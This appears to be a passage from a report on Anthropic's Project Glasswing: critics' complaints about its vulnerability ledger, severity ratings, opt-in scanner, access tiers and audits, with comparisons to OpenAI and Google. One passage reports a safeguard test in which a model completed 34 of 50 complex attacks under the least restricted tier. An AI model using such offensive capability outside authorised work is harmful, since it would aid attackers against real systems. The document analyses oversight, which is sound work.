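| Few CVEs credit Anthropic | Garrity | VulnCheck's public list and the CVE catalogue |
| Small models recognise the FreeBSD flaw when given the code | Fort | The code, and models that anyone can download |
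| Most of the pledge is credit, and partners own shares | Ottenheimer | Anthropic's announcement and its public filing |
| The Firefox exploits mostly used two bugs | Ottenheimer | Anthropic's summary, but not the individual attempts |
| The model remembered the fix for the FreeBSD flaw | Ottenheimer | The 2007 fix, but not the training data |
| Mythos is no better than other models at finding flaws | Schneier | No data given with the claim |

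VulnCheck's work shows why open data matters more than a neutral author. Garrity worked from public sources, so Cornelißen could check and correct his count of fixes within two days. Nobody can check Ottenheimer's claim about motive in the same way, because public records show who owns shares and when Anthropic filed, but not why it withheld the model.

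## Have developers changed their practice in response?

Since May, Anthropic has several times changed how it reports flaws and helps fix them, but it had announced or begun many of these changes before its best-known critics asked for them. It has responded most openly to maintainers. Outside critics are still waiting for a comparison with cheaper models, an estimate of the net effect and an independent audit. OpenAI and Google do some things better, but there is little sign that they do so because of criticism.

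The best evidence that a developer changed its practice because of a complaint is its own statement that it did. If the developer had promised the change before the complaint, the complaint can't have been the original reason, though it may have sped the change up. When a change closely follows a complaint that the developer never mentions, the cause could be public pressure, private feedback or coincidence.

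| Criticism | Who made it | What Anthropic did | Was it a response? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports arrive faster than people can write patches | Maintainers, by May | Tries to agree on a pace before sending a project many reports | Acknowledged, though the rule may be older |
| Almost nothing is patched | Schneier, 8 June | Said on 2 June that it would shift its support towards fixing | Already announced |
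| Reports should come with patches | Ottenheimer, by 8 June | Sends proposed fixes with its scanner's reports, from October | Already its practice in February |
| The basis for severity ratings is missing | VulnCheck, June | Published ratings from maintainers and outside firms, but not the factors behind them | Partly met, not acknowledged |
| The ledger is rarely updated and its totals don't match | Garrity, 8 September | Updated it on 2 October and 2 November, with notes on corrections | Partly met, not acknowledged |
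| Claude rates flaws too severely | Maintainers, by October | Conceded the complaint when it launched the scanner | Acknowledged, effect unclear |
| One company decides who gets the model | Ottenheimer, spring | Opened three levels of access to applicants on 6 October | Application scheme announced in April |
| Most of the support is credits | Ottenheimer, April | Added $35 million, all in credits | No change |

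### The report due in July

Anthropic had promised a public report within 90 days of launch, by 6 July. In flyingpenguin's *Executive Summary for Claude Mythos Project Glasswing* (2026), Ottenheimer advised companies to wait until then before making any strategy, purchasing or risk decision that depended on Mythos's claimed abilities. No separate July report has been found.

The update of 22 May, on day 45, covered both lessons and fixes, so it could count as the promised report. But Anthropic called it an initial update and said it would give "much more detail" once users had widely installed the patches. In the update, Anthropic advised software developers to release fixes sooner, and network defenders to install them sooner, require more than a password for logins, and keep thorough logs. Anthropic said this advice was not new. At launch, it had also planned to produce recommendations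 with leading security organisations, but it gave no date.

Critics thought readers had to take too much of the update on trust. Schneier welcomed the discoveries but thought there was "something fishy" about the data, without saying which figures bothered him. VulnCheck asked Anthropic to publish the measurements behind its severity ratings, and estimated that working through the candidates at the pace of the first 60 days would take about 2.4 years.

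That estimate includes every candidate, although some are duplicates or false alarms that maintainers shouldn't receive. Even so, Anthropic has not caught up, because it has kept adding candidates much faster than it sends reports.

### From finding flaws to fixing them

Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) that it would "steadily shift" its support from finding flaws towards disclosing them, fixing them and getting the fixes installed. Schneier's post complaining that almost nothing had been patched can't have prompted this, because it appeared six days later. In April, Anthropic had already listed larger-scale triage and automated patching among the subjects of its planned recommendations. Maintainers may have influenced the June announcement, because by May several had told Anthropic they were short of time.

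The shift led to some practical help. In May, Anthropic partnered with Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project, to help maintainers process bug reports. In August, it opened the Defender Advantage Fund, which SecurityWeek described as $35 million in Claude credits for organisations that help maintainers secure their projects. According to the technology site TNW (2026), the grants are for patching flaws in widely used projects, automating scanning and patching in ways other projects can copy, and designing software to rule out whole classes of attack. TNW interpreted the fund as connected to its own reporting that patching had fallen behind.

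Ottenheimer's objection that most of the support consists of credits for using Anthropic's product still applies. Adding the fund to the launch pledge raises the credits' share of the total from about 96% to 97%.

In June, a reader of Schneier's blog passed on Ottenheimer's question about why Anthropic did not generate a patch and attach it to each report. Anthropic had already begun doing this for some flaws. When it announced its first 500 high-severity findings in February, it described contributing patches that people had reviewed. In its disclosure policy, Anthropic says it includes a candidate patch where its tools produce one, labelled to show where the patch came from. Its dashboard shows how many flaws maintainers eventually fixed but not how many reports included patches, a figure that OpenAI's partner Trail of Bits publishes for its own reports.

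Anthropic has also tried to help companies repair their own code. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a scanning product that uses a newer restricted model. Customers receive each finding with a suggested fix, and a person has to approve every patch. Customers can't use the model directly, so more defenders benefit from it without getting a tool for attacks. SecurityWeek reported that the product was for Anthropic's enterprise customers, so it does little for open-source volunteers.

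### Corrections to the ledger

Anthropic published its ledger on 22 May and didn't update it for more than three months. Garrity wrote on 8 September that the first update had arrived only that week, while Anthropic dates an update to 26 August. Either way, outsiders waiting for news on 6 July would have found the same ledger as in May. Anthropic updated the ledger more often after Garrity's complaint, on 2 October and 2 November, but hasn't said why.

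Garrity had also objected that the ledger's dates were misleading. Anthropic now warns readers about one of them, the "date committed", and has relabelled another from "Reported to tracker" to "Discovered or logged". It also now says it will leave any wrong patch dates or advisory numbers it publishes visible and mark them as corrected. These improvements are small, but they help outsiders notice when the record changes.

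Anthropic made its ledger more accurate by removing duplicates from its November totals, but the correction immediately gave critics new grounds for criticism. VulnCheck made the duplicates one of its main complaints. It also reported what looked like a remaining bug that inflates the number of findings marked as disclosed.

Anthropic has met about half of VulnCheck's request on severity. By September, the ledger showed maintainers' ratings alongside Claude's. By November, the dashboard also let readers filter findings by who had rated them, and compared Claude's ratings with those of the outside firms. The scores for individual factors that Garrity wanted are still missing. The titles of two public findings include a score on the standard severity scale (9.1 for a flaw in Ghost, a publishing system, and 9.8 for one in Rocket.Chat, a messaging system), but maintainers can't tell from the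 score alone which assumption to dispute.

### The opt-in scanner

Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) introduced OSS Scanner on 8 October. Core maintainers apply by proposing a change that adds their project to the scanner's list. Anthropic decides whether the project is important enough, considering how exposed it is to remote attackers and how many people or other projects depend on it. It usually turns down brand-new projects. Anthropic's strongest models scan accepted projects periodically, free of charge, and the reports go to maintainers without human review. Gooding (2026), in *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*, noted that the reports come with proposed fixes.

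Anthropic gave its shortage of reviewers as the reason. It had found over 29,000 candidates and manually reviewed about 6,000. Some maintainers had also been asking for unreviewed reports since spring. By 22 May, Anthropic had sent 1,129 unreviewed reports, 71% of all its reports at the time. The scanner therefore turned an existing arrangement into a regular service. Poireault reported that its design was inspired by Google's OSS-Fuzz, a long-running service that automatically tests open-source software.

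Anthropic clearly acknowledged one criticism in the launch post. As Cornelißen pointed out, it conceded that some maintainers consider its severity ratings inflated. Claude's low ratings for curl's November batch might mean Anthropic had fixed the problem, but ratings for a less thoroughly checked project would be better evidence.

Anthropic also linked to a 2025 post by Stenberg about worthless AI-written reports, to show how much such reports had improved since. That doesn't address Stenberg's more recent complaint that accurate reports of trivial bugs arrive labelled as vulnerabilities.

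VulnCheck mainly objects that the scanner "shifts validation work to maintainers". It does, as curl's experience shows, but only for projects that sign up. Anthropic's information page, *OSS Scanner* (2026), describes the service as meant for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. This warning makes the arrangement fairer, though maintainers may not know how many reports they will get until the first batch arrives.

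Garrity's criticisms also conflict with each other. In September, he warned that the longer Anthropic held findings, the more likely others were to find the same flaws first. Sending reports without review gets them out sooner but leaves maintainers with more checking to do. Anthropic could address both criticisms only by paying for many more people to check findings, and it hasn't announced plans to do that.

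The shorter deadlines that begin in January also favour speed. If a maintainer doesn't answer within 15 days, Anthropic plans to bring in an outside coordinator and publish once the deadline expires. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for another 14 days. This year, curl stopped taking reports throughout July. If a project did the same under the new deadlines, a serious flaw reported on 1 July would reach its 30-day deadline on 31 July, the last day of the break. Anthropic can adjust deadlines in extenuating circumstances.

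### Who can use the models

On 6 October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, under which security professionals can apply to use its models with fewer restrictions. Opening applications addresses part of the complaint from critics who called Glasswing a closed club, but it wasn't originally a response to them, since Anthropic had mentioned the coming programme in a footnote to the April launch. Todd reported that regional hospitals, municipal utilities, open-source maintainers and individual researchers with a record of finding flaws can apply for the broadest level, Defense Access. A higher level, Red Team Access, allows organisations to carry out authorised attacks on systems. Glasswing's existing members move to the highest level, where Anthropic and the US government review each applicant together.

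Anthropic published results from a test of these levels on 50 attempts at complex attacks, The Hacker News reported. Its safeguards blocked 46 attempts under Defense Access and none under Red Team Access, where the model completed 34, the same number as with no safeguards. For those attacks, keeping criminals from using the model at that level therefore depended on vetting applicants and monitoring their activity. The figures don't measure how often the safeguards interfere with ordinary defensive work.

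Anthropic still decides who qualifies for the October programme, although in April it suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually be the best place for this kind of work.

### Machine-checked proofs

Anthropic and its partner Theorem have taken a different approach to making software safer. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases, Claude found and patched bugs before it could complete the proof.

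A formal proof covers every input that fits its assumptions, while testing covers only the inputs someone has tried. A computer checks each step of the proof. Such proofs used to take a huge amount of expert work. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years. One of the new proofs covers certain test programs built from a library for RISC-V, a type of computer chip. It shows that these programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

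The formal proofs are best treated as a separate effort, since Glasswing's critics had asked for fewer false alarms, more fixes and better evidence, but not for proofs. The proofs do avoid one of Glasswing's problems, because a successful check doesn't depend on Anthropic's opinion of its own model and there is no severity rating to dispute. They also fit the August fund's aim of ruling out whole classes of attack.

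A proof's usefulness depends on the property it establishes, so the number of libraries with proofs is no better a measure of safety than the number of flaws found. The RISC-V result, for example, covers single-threaded programs, which do one thing at a time, and does not cover larger inputs. People who change a library also have to update its proof, so the value of the 123 proofs will depend partly on whether maintainers adopt them.

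### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's Patch the Planet avoids some of the problems that maintainers have had with Anthropic, because engineers check the security issues first and write patches for some of them. OpenAI and Trail of Bits announced both practices when they introduced the programme, so these were part of its original design. They may have known about maintainers' complaints, or they may have reached the same conclusion as Anthropic about where the bottleneck was.

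OpenAI came closer to acknowledging a criticism in its dispute with the Midas Project, but that was about safeguards rather than help for defenders.

Google's CodeMender had been contributing patches for months before FFmpeg's developers complained in autumn 2025, so the tool is poor evidence that the complaint changed Google's practice. A maintainer also can't tell from Google's total of accepted fixes whether the next report will come with a patch.

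None of the three companies has published an outside audit of its results. The people who check each company's findings and patches work for or with that company, and can catch mistakes before a maintainer sees them. An auditor would check the company's published claims and report any errors publicly.

### What critics are still waiting for

#### A baseline comparison

Anthropic has not published a test in which Mythos Preview and a cheaper model search the same large body of code on the same budget. In May, it conceded that many public models can already find large numbers of vulnerabilities, even if they miss the most sophisticated ones. Fort and other critics had been arguing something similar. Anthropic did not say how many of its findings the public models would have missed.

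Every total on the dashboard combines findings from Mythos Preview, related models and other Claude models, and readers can filter by severity and date but not by model. Anthropic's list of what goes into each ledger file doesn't include the model's name either, so the file may not show whether a restricted model found a flaw, even once Anthropic has fully revealed it. Adding the name would be an easy first step, though a public model might also have been able to find a flaw that Mythos Preview found.

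Outsiders may soon be able to run the comparison themselves. Researchers with a record of finding flaws can apply for access, and all three access levels include Claude Mythos 5.1. If Anthropic accepts them, they would be testing a newer model than the one it announced in April.

#### Reproducible methods

Anthropic has gone further. For flaws it has revealed, it publishes ledger files that can include steps to reproduce them. In May, it also began offering its search software to trusted security teams. By June, it had released an open-source framework for finding vulnerabilities, as shown by the title of a forum thread from binyu, *Anthropic's open-source framework for AI-powered vulnerability discovery*. One commenter there compared such tools to the jigs woodworkers build for their own workshops, which are useful to study but easy enough to make yourself.

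People can use these releases to confirm a flaw or start their own search, but not to repeat the searches behind Anthropic's totals. Repeating them would require the exact model and instructions, the number of attempts on each project, and a record of the attempts that found nothing. Without that record, outsiders can't work out how much it costs to find a serious flaw.

#### An estimate of the net effect

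The dashboard doesn't estimate how many attacks the fixes prevented or how much attackers gained. It doesn't track whether the fixes were installed either, so even its measure of the benefit to defenders is incomplete. The partner survey could have helped, but according to Todd, fewer than half of the partners that answered disclosed how many flaws they had patched. The survey therefore lacks a full count of patched flaws, let alone of prevented attacks.

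Anthropic can't see most attacks, so it would be unfair to expect it to measure the net effect alone. It could more easily ask partners how many systems had received each fix, and publish the results along with the number of partners that didn't answer.

#### An independent audit

No one has published an independent audit of the dashboard. Anthropic provides a hash for each version of the page, so readers can check that the figures match a separate data file. This check would catch an altered copy but not a miscount of the patches by Anthropic, because the page and the file would contain the same mistake.

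An auditor would need to see the reports that are still private and the tens of thousands of candidates that no outside firm has reviewed. Confidentiality is an obstacle because many of these flaws have no fix, but it needn't prevent an audit. Anthropic already shows unpatched flaws to six outside firms. One of them, or a firm with no other work from Anthropic, could check a sample and publish the error rates without naming the software.
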